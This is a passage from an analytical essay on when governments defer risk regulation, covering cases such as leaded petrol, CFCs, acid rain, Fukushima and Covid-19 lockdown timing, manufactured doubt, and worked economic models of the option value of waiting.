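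Hrudey and Leiss (2003), in *Risk management and precaution*, urge people who manage risks to understand both false alarms and missed dangers. How many of each to expect depends partly on how common real dangers are. If 50 of 1,000 new chemicals are dangerous, a test that flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones will miss 5 dangerous chemicals and wrongly flag 95 safe ones. If governments acted on every such result, most of the chemicals they acted against would be safe. Hansen and Tickner suggest that in practice governments demand so much evidence before acting that they raise few false alarms and miss more dangers. That is plausible, but it cannot be tested with their 88 cases.

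### Evidence from broader samples

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair test by using cases compiled before the answers were clear. He took 31 health warnings, dating from 1948 to 1971, from Edward Lawless's 1977 account of public controversies over technology and checked them against later science. He judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from government officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it was right. The result suggests that believing every prominent alarm would lead to many mistakes, but it does not show how often governments overreacted, because Mazur studied warnings rather than regulations.

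The broadest sample of risks comes from a project on American and European regulation that Jonathan Wiener and colleagues published as *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) describe the sampling in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They pooled nearly 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, merged the duplicates into 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. They then scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004. The lists came mostly from academic research on how people perceive risk, so the sample is not perfectly neutral, but nobody chose a risk based on how it turned out.

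The political scientist David Vogel studied prominent cases and concluded that Europe became more precautionary than the United States around 1990. In the random sample, only 5 of the 100 risks followed that pattern, and the most common finding was that the two sides were equally strict. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, attribute the difference mainly to how the cases were chosen. They found that each side was strict about particular risks. The United States, for example, took more precautions than Europe against the spread of mad cow disease through donated blood.

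However, their scores only compare governments with each other. If Europe and the United States both regulated a chemical ten years late, or both banned a harmless one, they would tie. The study therefore cannot show whether regulators more often act too slowly or too hastily. To find out, researchers would have to take the same random sample and record, for each risk, when the first credible warning came, what governments did and what scientists later found. Even then, simply counting errors would give a needless label on a sweetener the same weight as decades of lead in children's blood.

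## How governments justified waiting, and what ended the wait

The table compares the main deferrals, counting the years from the first credible public warning to the main regulation.

| Case | First warning | Deferral | Main regulation | Years | Reason given for waiting | Who did the research | Deadline for a decision | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1925 | 1926 | 1973 | 48 | No good grounds yet for a ban | Mostly the industry | None | A new clean air law, then a court order |
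| CFCs in spray cans (US) | 1974 | 1976 | 1978 | 4 | Better data would come soon, at little cost | Government and universities | 1978 | Scientific advice |
| CFCs in other uses | 1974 | 1980 | 1987 | 13 | The science had changed | Government and universities | None until a court order in 1986 | A lawsuit and the ozone hole |
| Acid rain (US) | 1974 | 1984 | 1990 | 16 | Unclear which emissions harmed which lakes | A federal programme | None | A new president and Senate leader |
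| Carbon dioxide (US) | 1979 | 1983 | 2010, repealed 2026 | 31 | Research first, since the harm seemed distant | Government and universities | None | A Supreme Court ruling |
| Tsunami at Fukushima | 2002 | 2002 | 2013 | 11 | Seismologists disagreed | The plant's owner and civil engineers | None enforced | The 2011 accident |
| Derivatives (US) | 1994 | 1998 | 2010 | 16 | New rules might unsettle existing contracts | Financial agencies | None | The 2008 crisis |
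| Mad cow disease (UK) | 1989 | 1989 | 1996 | 7 | A similar sheep disease had never infected people | Government scientists | None | Ten unusual human cases |

William Clark's 1922 letter about leaded petrol was private, so the count of years starts with Yandell Henderson's speech in 1925. The table's row on mad cow disease covers only the risk to people. Ministers banned the riskiest organs from food within months of their advisers' report, but the strictest controls did not come until 1996.

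Only the wait over spray cans had a decision date from the start, and it ended on time. It also helped that people could easily do without the sprays. This was one of only two cases in which the evidence a government said it needed arrived and largely settled the decision. The other was mad cow disease, where the surveillance unit found the human cases it had been set up to look for.

### Reasons about the evidence

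Governments gave seven main reasons for waiting. Three were about the evidence: that there was too little of it, that experts disagreed about it, and that a short wait for more would do little harm. Research can, in principle, address all three.

In 1925, a lack of evidence was a good reason to delay a decision on leaded petrol, because the fuel was off the market during the first study. It was a poor reason by 1959. The fuel had then been on sale for 33 years without the research that the first committee had asked for, and the seller lost nothing while that research went undone.

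Disagreement among experts matters when the two sides would choose different policies. The disagreement over acid rain mattered until 1983, because expensive controls might have achieved little if acid rain did not decrease in proportion to emissions. The dispute among seismologists over Fukushima was a reason to delay ordering a huge sea wall, but not to delay the calculation or the cheaper protections, which made sense even if the chance of a large tsunami was fairly low.

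The argument that a short delay does little harm was sound for spray cans, because the Academy's advisers had calculated the harm from a two-year wait. It failed for carbon dioxide, because the wait had no fixed length and the gas stays in the air for centuries. A government that uses this argument should be able to say how long the delay will last and how much harm each extra year would do.

### Reasons about the remedy and the public

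The other four reasons can still apply when the science is settled, so a government that relies on them may not be waiting for evidence.

One justification for waiting is that immediate action would be costly or badly designed. That was a fair criticism of the 1983 acid rain bill, which required scrubbers even where low-sulphur coal would have been cheaper. It was a poor reason for delay at Fukushima, where the plant's owner considered mainly the most expensive defences. An objection to one remedy justifies delay only if it also applies to the cheaper ones. Industry cost forecasts also need checking. Refiners greatly overestimated how many refineries the lead rules would close, and sulphur allowances sold for much less than most forecasters expected.

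Governments also argue that acting alone is futile. American limits on carbon dioxide could not have stopped global warming, since most emissions came from other countries, although this was also a reason to negotiate a treaty. Opponents of derivatives rules similarly warned that business would move to London. Their argument was weaker, because a country that makes its own firms hold more capital gives its taxpayers some protection whatever other countries do, while a country that cuts carbon dioxide gets only a small part of the benefit.

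Existing rules or voluntary care can be enough. Congress never passed its bills on recombinant DNA, but the National Institutes of Health's guidelines worked well without legislation, partly because the agency could withhold grants from laboratories that broke them. The voluntary agreement among six securities firms in the 1990s was a poor substitute for regulating derivatives because it left out insurers such as AIG. Before relying on such an arrangement, a government needs to know whether it covers the firms that create most of the risk and what happens to firms that ignore it.

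None of these cases clearly justified keeping quiet to avoid panic. The closest is derivatives in 1998, when officials feared that asking whether to regulate swaps would cast doubt on whether they were legally binding. The fear had some basis, because doubt alone can reduce a financial contract's value. British ministers had no such reason to reassure people about beef, since telling people about a risk does not make meat more infectious. Their reassurance also destroyed trust that the government needed later.

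### Manufactured doubt

An industry that would lose money from regulation has a reason to keep a scientific question open. *The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda. Its examples include asbestos companies, opioid manufacturers and the National Football League, which obscured the link between football and a brain disease.

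The epidemiologist David Michaels, who later ran the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, described the method in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). The title comes from a cigarette company's 1969 memo, which said "Doubt is our product". Michaels argued that companies rarely need to prove a product safe, because they can hire consultants to reanalyse the data behind an alarming study and then tell regulators that the science is disputed. The consultants might, for example, regroup the workers in the study until the effect shrinks.

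A company can also create doubt without falsifying anything. Suppose a chemical triples the rate of a disease, from 1 percent of people to 3 percent. A study of 100 exposed and 100 unexposed people would find about three cases in the exposed group and one in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the company pays for ten such studies, the researchers in nearly all of them will truthfully report no statistically significant effect. Combined, the studies would show about 30 cases against 10, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. But a lobbyist can present them as ten studies that found no harm.

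*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 sources and found that eight corporate sectors had repeatedly tried to influence science, including by manipulating research methods. The researchers looked for sources about corporate influence, so the review shows how companies exert it rather than how often they do.

The dispute over CFCs followed a similar course. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) reports that industry representatives and other sceptics argued that ozone loss was not real, or that it was real but did not matter, or that volcanoes caused it. These objections do not fit together well as a scientific position, but they all support the conclusion that governments should not regulate CFCs.

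Robert Kehoe's research on lead is harder to classify because the experiments were real and he seems to have believed his conclusions. The manufacturers who funded him benefited without false results because he studied healthy adults rather than children. Funding can distort what a government knows just by determining which questions researchers ask.

An official who has to judge whether doubt is honest can look at how the doubters behave:

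- Honest doubters can usually say what finding would change their minds, and they want someone to do the study.
- They accept that uncertainty runs in both directions, so the harm could be worse than the central estimate as well as milder.
- Scientists with nothing to gain share at least some of their doubts.
- Their private documents match their public statements. This is the most telling evidence, but it usually emerges only through lawsuits, long after the decision.

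Critics reply that histories like *Merchants of Doubt* understate real scientific disagreement. In an article published by the Independent Institute, a member of William Nierenberg's acid rain panel complained that Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote the book, had relied on secondary sources instead of first-hand information. He wrote that she had relied on Gene Likens for acid rain, and that Likens's research funding gave him a stake. The panel member also had a stake, since the book criticised his friends and the panel's report. His charge against Likens is also weak, because later research supported Likens's main findings.

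The general point deserves more weight than that article gives it. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimates of ozone loss in the early 1980s without any company paying it to do so. The Japanese seismologists disagreed for sound geological reasons. Judging by the minutes, the members of Nierenberg's climate committee also seem to have broadly accepted the summary that its critics blame on him. In each case a lobbyist could have quoted real doubts to justify waiting, and an official who dismissed every doubt that helped an industry would have ignored good scientists along with hired ones.

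Officials have less need to judge anyone's motives if the law puts the burden of proof on the seller, as it does for new medicines.

### What ends a wait

Evidence alone seldom ended these waits. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation of why governments act when they do. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon described three largely separate streams. Problems compete for officials' attention, experts and campaigners work out possible solutions, and politics changes with elections and the public mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which someone can bring the three together. Kingdon called the people who invest time and money in doing this policy entrepreneurs.

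By 1989, scientists had described the problem of acid rain in the United States, and economists had proposed allowance trading as a solution. Political support was missing until a new president and a new Senate leader provided it. A change of government can also lead to the removal of regulations, as the 2026 repeal of US limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles shows.

Disasters are the most obvious way for a policy window to open. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses the political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition of a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. The 1989 *Exxon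 Valdez* oil spill off Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress over the Oil Pollution Act, which passed the next year. But many disasters change little, and a single one usually has less effect than several in a row.

Slow harms rarely produce a focusing event. Lead built up in children's blood for decades, and the damage never became news on any one day. DeLeo and colleagues note that officials usually learn of public health problems gradually, as the statistics accumulate. The Antarctic ozone hole was an intermediate case, because the ozone had thinned over several years but most people heard about it all at once. A long-running measurement programme may be the only way to produce a shock before a slow hazard does severe harm.

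People also disagree over what an event means. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed the main issues under discussion, and that interest groups often tried to widen or contain the debate. After the 1998 rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, for example, one side saw proof that unregulated trading was dangerous, while the other saw private firms fixing a problem they had caused. Birkland (2018) later warned against assuming that an event removes ambiguity and so speeds up the right policy. A single flood proves that flooding is possible, but provides little evidence about whether to expect the next one in 50 years or in 5,000.

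Greater attention after a disaster does not always bring more votes for environmental bills. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, Kahn (2007) studied how members of the US House of Representatives voted after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the chemical leak at Bhopal, the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal in New York. Members were on average less likely to support the 15 bills tied to these events than other environmental bills. The comparison drew on 380 measures from 1973 to 2002, according to *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007). Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to become more supportive. Kahn's result is compatible with Birkland's, because a disaster can bring a bill to a vote without winning over its opponents.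 The bills that followed disasters may also have been more demanding than the others.

The book *Policy Shock* is the most detailed comparison of what governments do after disasters, covering oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. In its final chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) stress that some crises lead to no significant regulation, perhaps including Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings, and that the acid rain programme of 1990 came without a crisis. They chose cases in which rules had changed, to see how the change happened, so the book cannot show how often disasters lead to reform.

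Governments' responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to stricter standards and new institutions. In an earlier talk on the project, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) listed conditions that favor significant change over cosmetic change: officials had already worked on a reform that someone blocked, the harm is severe with clear victims and villains, and people feel that the same thing could happen to them. Even then, the process often takes a decade or more, so a disaster may end the deferral long before it produces finished rules.

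Courts can also end a delay, and they do not need public attention to do it. Judges gave the US Environmental Protection Agency 30 days to decide about lead, ordered it to reach a decision on CFCs, and told it to judge the evidence on greenhouse gases. They largely left the content of the decisions to the agency but did not let it keep postponing them. Courts can do this only if a law already gives the agency a duty and somebody has the right to sue. No such lawsuit was possible over derivatives after Congress exempted most of the market from regulation.

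Cheap substitutes also shortened some waits. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in spray cans with cheaper gases, and many power stations could switch to low-sulphur coal. But if a government waits for a substitute before regulating, companies may have too little reason to develop one. DuPont largely stopped looking for alternatives to CFCs when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when limits looked likely again.

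### Are rules made after a crisis worse?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has made the best-known case that laws written in a crisis are poor ones. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argued that Congress passes major financial laws only in a crisis, when it knows little about what has happened, so it adopts ready-made proposals that fit the problem badly. She also argued that the American political system makes these laws hard to repeal. If she is right, a country that waits for a disaster before regulating suffers both the disaster and the poor rules that follow.

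Romano (2024) later tested parts of this argument in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, which examined 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She classed ten as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. By that definition, Congress passed about one important banking law every two years around crises and one every four years otherwise. The crisis laws were more complex and led to more regulation, although one of the three crises had much less effect than the others. But Romano says these differences do not make the crisis laws ill-judged, since a complicated banking system may need complicated rules.

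Fifteen of the 25 laws came outside crises, so crises are not the only route to reform. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, measured the importance of laws differently and found that the crisis explanation fits securities laws well but banking laws much less well. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) traces seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that close elections and a large bank merger also set off reforms. It also disputes the claim that Congress adopts ready-made plans, because most proposals changed substantially as they moved through Congress.

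There is better evidence that crisis laws get less scrutiny. According to *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Congress often passed them without a hearing on the bill and under rules that restricted amendments. *Patterns of Lawmaking* (2017), a study of 11,584 American laws, found that Congress passed laws faster during crises and that those laws were longer. Staronova and Sloboda report a similar pattern in Slovakia, which had a good record of adopting standards for careful law-making but used them less after Covid-19 struck.

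A hurried process makes mistakes more likely, but none of these studies measured whether the resulting rules worked worse. That would require comparing how much each law reduced a risk, and at what cost, with similar laws passed in calmer times. The cases in the table are mixed. Congress exempted most derivatives in 2000, with no crisis under way, and had to reverse itself ten years later. Japan wrote its new nuclear rules after a catastrophe, and they included deadlines that could shut a reactor down, which the old system lacked. But some of Britain's emergency controls on beef stayed in force for years after the evidence had stopped supporting them.

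It also matters whether lawmakers worked on the rules before the disaster. Members of Congress had been arguing over oil spill legislation long before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, so they did not have to write a law from scratch in a rush. A government that defers regulation can use the time to draft the rules it would want if the warning proved right.

A government can also plan to correct the rules afterwards. Romano recommends that legislators regularly reassess financial laws so they can simplify or repair what they passed in a hurry. Balleisen raises the possibility of a permanent, independent body to investigate crises, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Such a body would have its staff and powers in place before a disaster, and could check later whether anyone had followed its advice.

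## When waiting for evidence is rational

Economists have studied the option value of waiting since the 1970s, and their models help to show when a deferral makes sense.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner deciding whether to develop a wilderness without knowing how much people will later value it. A planner who floods a valley for a dam cannot restore it if people come to prize such valleys, but one who leaves it alone can still build the dam if few people turn out to care. Leaving the valley alone is therefore worth more than its average benefit, even to a planner who does not mind risk, because the planner can still use whatever people learn later. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year.

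The option value of waiting was originally an argument for precaution, since it favoured holding back an activity that could do permanent damage. A government that defers regulation usually does the opposite and lets the activity continue while it studies the danger.

*Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* (Pindyck, 2000) points out that regulation can be irreversible too. A power company that has installed a scrubber cannot get its money back if acid rain turns out to be harmless. Such unrecoverable costs are a reason to regulate later, but they have to be weighed against the risk of irreparable damage, which is a reason to regulate sooner. The economists who disagreed over when to cut carbon emissions were weighing the same two considerations.

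Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which the choice between acting now and waiting is close. A policy costs $2 billion and permanently ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton that remains in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The discount rate is 4 percent, and 2 percent of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. Waiting ten years, and then acting only if the damage has risen to $30, is worth $87 million more than acting now, even though acting now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by preventing damage worth $2.5 billion. If only 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting.

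Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this example. If the later damage is either $0 or $40 a ton, the average stays the same, but waiting becomes better than acting by $506 million. The higher damage in the bad case doesn't affect the comparison, because the government would then have the policy in place after year ten whether or not it had waited. The comparison depends on the money the government would regret spending if the pollution proved harmless.

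That reasoning works only if the government can still act in time once evidence of harm arrives. The damage in Pindyck's example builds up gradually, so a ten-year delay adds a limited amount, but a catastrophe may leave no later opportunity to act. Pindyck also cautions that the assumption in the main models that none of the cost of regulation can be recovered may be extreme.

### A worked example

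Suppose that restricting an activity costs $10 billion and prevents all harm. Scientists estimate a 20 percent chance that the activity is dangerous. If the government waits and detects a real danger in time, it pays $10 billion for the restriction, and the activity does another $10 billion of harm in the meantime. If it fails to detect the danger in time, the harm is $1 trillion. If the activity is harmless, waiting costs nothing.

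Acting now costs 10 whether or not the danger is real. The expected cost of waiting, meaning the average over many such decisions, depends on how reliably the government detects the danger:

1. If detection is certain, a real danger costs 10 + 10 = 20. It has a 20 percent chance of being real, so waiting costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, less than acting now.
2. If the government detects nine real dangers in ten, a real danger costs 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118 on average. Waiting then costs 0.2 × 118 = 23.6, more than twice as much as acting now.
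3. To find the break-even point, call the chance of detection *d* and set the two costs equal: 0.2 × [20*d* + 1,000(1 − *d*)] = 10. This gives *d* = 950/980, or about 97 percent.

The government could also wait but adopt a monitoring rule that costs 1 and raises the chance of detection from 90 to 99 percent. A real danger would then cost 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.8 on average. Waiting would cost 0.2 × 29.8, or about 6, and the monitoring would bring the total to about 7. That is less than the cost of acting now and much less than the cost of waiting without the rule. Waiting with the rule would remain cheaper than acting now as long as the monitoring cost less than about 4.

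A measure that generates evidence can be worth so much because rare failures account for most of the cost of waiting. In the second case, the one danger in ten that the government misses accounts for 20 of the total cost of 23.6. Monitoring would still be worthwhile if it raised some false alarms, because wrongly flagging one harmless activity in ten as dangerous would add only 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 to the cost.

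In this example, a danger counts as detected in time only if scientists find it, someone tells the government, officials believe the finding, and they act on it before the harm occurs. TEPCO had the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate for nearly three years before it told the regulator, so that danger would count as undetected. Few governments could honestly claim that all of these steps would happen in time in 97 cases out of 100.

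The answer also depends on the other assumptions, which the table varies one at a time. The last column gives the chance of detection at which waiting without the monitoring rule costs the same as acting now.

| Assumption | Acting now | Waiting, 90% detection | Waiting with monitoring, 99% detection | Break-even detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 23.6 | 7.0 | 97% |
| Danger has a 5% chance of being real | 10 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 82% |
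| Danger has a 50% chance of being real | 10 | 59.0 | 15.9 | 100% |
| Missed danger costs 10,000 | 10 | 203.6 | 25.0 | 99.7% |
| Interim harm is 30 | 10 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 99% |
| Restriction costs 30 | 30 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 89% |

If the danger has a 50% chance of being real, waiting is no better than acting now, even with perfect detection. If the loss from a missed danger is 10,000, a monitoring system that fails once in 100 times is no longer good enough. Waiting looks best when the restriction is expensive, the danger is unlikely and the interim harm is small. The Academy's advisers checked the last condition in 1976 by calculating how much ozone would be lost because of a two-year delay.

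The example also assumes that the government cannot recover any of the cost of restricting. Suppose instead that it restricts now, research shows whether the activity is harmless, and lifting the restriction on a harmless activity recovers 6 of the 10. Acting now then costs 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, which is less than waiting with monitoring. This assumes that the research never wrongly finds a dangerous activity harmless. The early limits on recombinant DNA were also easy to lift.

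### Harm that grows

The interim harm in the example is fixed, but some harms grow quickly. A harm that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5). Suppose the government is certain to detect the danger but restricts a week later than planned. The interim harm is then 50 instead of 10, and the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (10 + 50) = 12, which is more than the loss from acting now. With a delay of about 20 days, the interim harm would reach 1,000, so detecting the danger would hardly be better than missing it.

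Britain faced this problem in March 2020. On 9 March Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that people might tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. He was treating public patience as something the government could not get back once it was used up, like the money spent on a scrubber. On 16 March the government's scientific advisers thought that cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later they estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. An epidemic grows about two and a half times in a week at the first rate and about fourfold at the second.

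On 16 March 2020, the UK government advised people to isolate if they were ill and to keep their distance from others. It ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry described the response as "too little, too late" and concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It cited modelling in which the earlier lockdown would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48 percent of the total. It also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the government had introduced restrictions sooner, so waiting may have led the government to adopt the most expensive measure.

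The estimate of 23,000 deaths soon drew criticism. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the inquiry had overstated the figure's certainty by claiming in its summary that modelling had "established" it. The office had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who gave evidence about the model, that the model moved both the lockdown and the advice of 16 March a week earlier. The figure therefore does not measure the effect of the lockdown alone. Two longstanding critics of lockdowns, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accused the inquiry of presenting speculation as fact, as Johnston (2026) reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

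Ben Connah, replying for the inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepted that "established" was too definite. He noted that the main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths, and that the inquiry based its finding about timing on all the evidence it heard.

The regulator's second point matters most for the question of whether Britain needed a compulsory lockdown. The statistician Simon Wood argued in 2021 that infections had probably begun to fall before 23 March, which would mean that voluntary changes were responsible for much of the decline. But to estimate the harm from a week's delay, it makes sense to move all the measures together, as the model did. The figure also covers only the first wave, and some people whom earlier measures would have saved might have caught the virus the next winter. The figure is uncertain, but it is hard to see how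 a week's delay could have done little harm while infections were multiplying so fast.

### Harm already under way

People who died of Covid-19 had typically caught it about three weeks earlier. If infections double every three days, they double seven times in three weeks, a 128-fold increase. A government that watched only the death count would have been judging the epidemic by its size three weeks earlier, when it was less than 1 percent as large.

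*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models the delay between an action and the catastrophe it may cause. It compares the problem to skating on thinning ice, where the first crack appears some time before the ice breaks. A skater who notices the crack may still be able to turn back, but the planner in the model can observe only the break. Going further than anyone has before is an experiment whose result arrives after an unknown delay.

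Earlier economic models mostly avoided this difficulty. Some assumed that a catastrophe strikes as soon as an activity crosses the threshold, so a government that has seen no disaster knows it is still safe. Others assumed that the catastrophe was inevitable and that policy could only postpone or soften it. Liski and Salanié instead calculate the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, which they call the legacy of the past. The legacy is larger after a rapid recent increase in the activity than after a slow one. It shrinks as time passes without a disaster, provided that the activity does not increase further.

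How quickly the chance of a disaster falls during years without visible harm depends on how long the harm takes to appear. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is already under way, and that such a disaster has a 20 percent chance of becoming visible each year. After five years without visible harm, the chance that one is under way is (0.2 × 0.8⁵) / (0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8), or about 8 percent. If the yearly chance of its becoming visible is only 2 percent, the chance after five years is still about 18 percent. Officials who are reassured by a few years without visible harm are assuming that the harm would have appeared by now. That was a poor assumption for leaded petrol, which did its damage over decades.

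When a catastrophe may already be coming, the best policy depends on whether restraint would still reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié consider a pandemic that could overwhelm hospitals. If the government gives great weight to economic activity and relatively little to deaths, a higher chance that a hospital collapse is already on its way makes it less cautious, because it wants the economic gains it can still get before the collapse. If it gives more weight to saving lives, the higher chance makes it impose a stricter lockdown early, so that hospitals would be less crowded if the collapse came, and let infections rise again later if nothing happens.

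The first result gives a reasonable basis for fatalism, but only where cutting back now would do little to reduce the damage.

### Knowledge and control

The worked example assumes that a restriction costs as much later as it does now. The historian of science David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this assumption is often wrong. When a technology is new, a government can change it fairly easily but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology for the government to change it easily. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

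In the example, suppose that the cost of the restriction rises from 10 to 40 by the time the government knows enough to want it. Even with certain detection, waiting then costs 0.2 × (40 + 10) = 10, so it no longer has any advantage over acting now.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but that governments have often coped with it. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of engine emits pollutants that scientists already understand. In aviation and nuclear power, designers can build in several layers of protection against failures that nobody can fully predict. Risks from laboratory research have been easier to manage than risks from products already in wide use. The dilemma is more serious when a technology does harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad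 capability with no clear boundaries.

Even in the easier cases, regulation usually arrives late and then catches up. According to the article, this counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime.

The case for waiting also depends on where better evidence comes from. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the case for holding a technology back can reverse when the evidence comes from using it. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 40 of damage a year. One year of use loses 2 on average (10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2). But if that year shows whether the technology is harmful, and the government can stop its use if so, there is a 70 percent chance of gaining another 10 in the second year. That chance is worth 7 on average,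 so the trial gains 5 overall. If nobody can give up the technology once they have adopted it, two years of full use lose 4 on average.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had reached a more cautious conclusion in 2023 by assuming that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Whether this assumption fits depends on the hazard. Biologists could test the dangers of recombinant DNA in sealed laboratories, but some effects of a product appear only when many people use it. Gans's argument is strongest for harms that appear early and stop when use stops. It gives little support for learning about catastrophes by experience, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

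### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need probabilities, which a government facing ambiguity does not have. Official guidance in force until 2023 allowed American agencies to defer a decision when they lacked data, while noting that delay has costs too. But as Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an agency that lacks the information to decide will usually also lack the information to work out what a delay would cost.

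Sometimes the exact probability does not matter. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which tests whether a policy would be worthwhile across the whole plausible range. A rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. In the worked example, waiting with monitoring is the cheapest of the three options for any probability of danger between about 1 and 30 percent. Experts who disagree over whether the risk is 3 percent or 25 percent can therefore agree to wait and monitor.

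If the plausible range is too wide for this, a government might use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second seems clearly wiser.

In the worked example, the worst possible loss is 10 if the government acts now, 1,000 if it waits and 1,001 if it waits with monitoring. Under maximin, the government should therefore act now, even if the chance of danger is one in a million. Waiting with monitoring ranks last because maximin includes the cost of monitoring but not the large reduction in the chance of disaster.

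The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suited only special circumstances:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The person choosing cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions, adding that the threat must be realistic. He thought that both climate change and genetically modified crops qualified. Sunstein replies that the example of genetically modified crops now looks badly out of date, which is a warning about how easily people can convince themselves that the conditions apply.

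Sunstein rejects two of the objections to maximin. The first, which economists have long made, is that the rule makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. He answers that this assumes the person choosing has probabilities to work with, when the rule is meant for cases where there are none. The second is that such cases never occur. He thinks they do, but rarely, and that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

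His more serious objection is that maximin ignores what people give up to avoid the worst case. If they give up almost nothing, everyone would agree to avoid it, so the rule hardly matters. In real policy disputes, they usually give up a lot. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would ban it, although most societies could easily absorb the loss. Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what a government loses by ruling it out. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities.

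Sunstein had earlier proposed two principles that are less rigid than maximin. For irreversible harm, a government should be willing to pay something now to keep its options open, as Arrow and Fisher's planner would. For catastrophic harm, it should take even unlikely disasters seriously and may pay more for a margin of safety than the disasters' expected cost would justify. Neither principle specifies how much to pay. Almost any loss is irreversible in some sense, including the money a company spends complying with a rule, so to be useful the first principle needs a threshold for how serious the loss must be.

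### Catastrophes on both sides

Precaution can also carry a risk of catastrophe, both in research on novel pathogens and in other fields. A ban on a new energy source might leave millions of people in poverty. Sunstein warns that avoiding one worst case may eliminate the chance of a "miracle" or create dangers that are just as hard to estimate.

To include this in the worked example, suppose that any restriction has a 1 percent chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000. The expected cost of restricting doubles from 10 to 20. The detection rate at which waiting breaks even falls from 97 to about 93 percent, and waiting with monitoring has an expected cost of about 9, less than half that of acting now. Maximin is much less useful here. The worst outcome is now a loss of 1,010 if the government acts at once and 1,020 if it waits, so acting is still the maximin choice, but only because one disaster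 is smaller than the other by 10.

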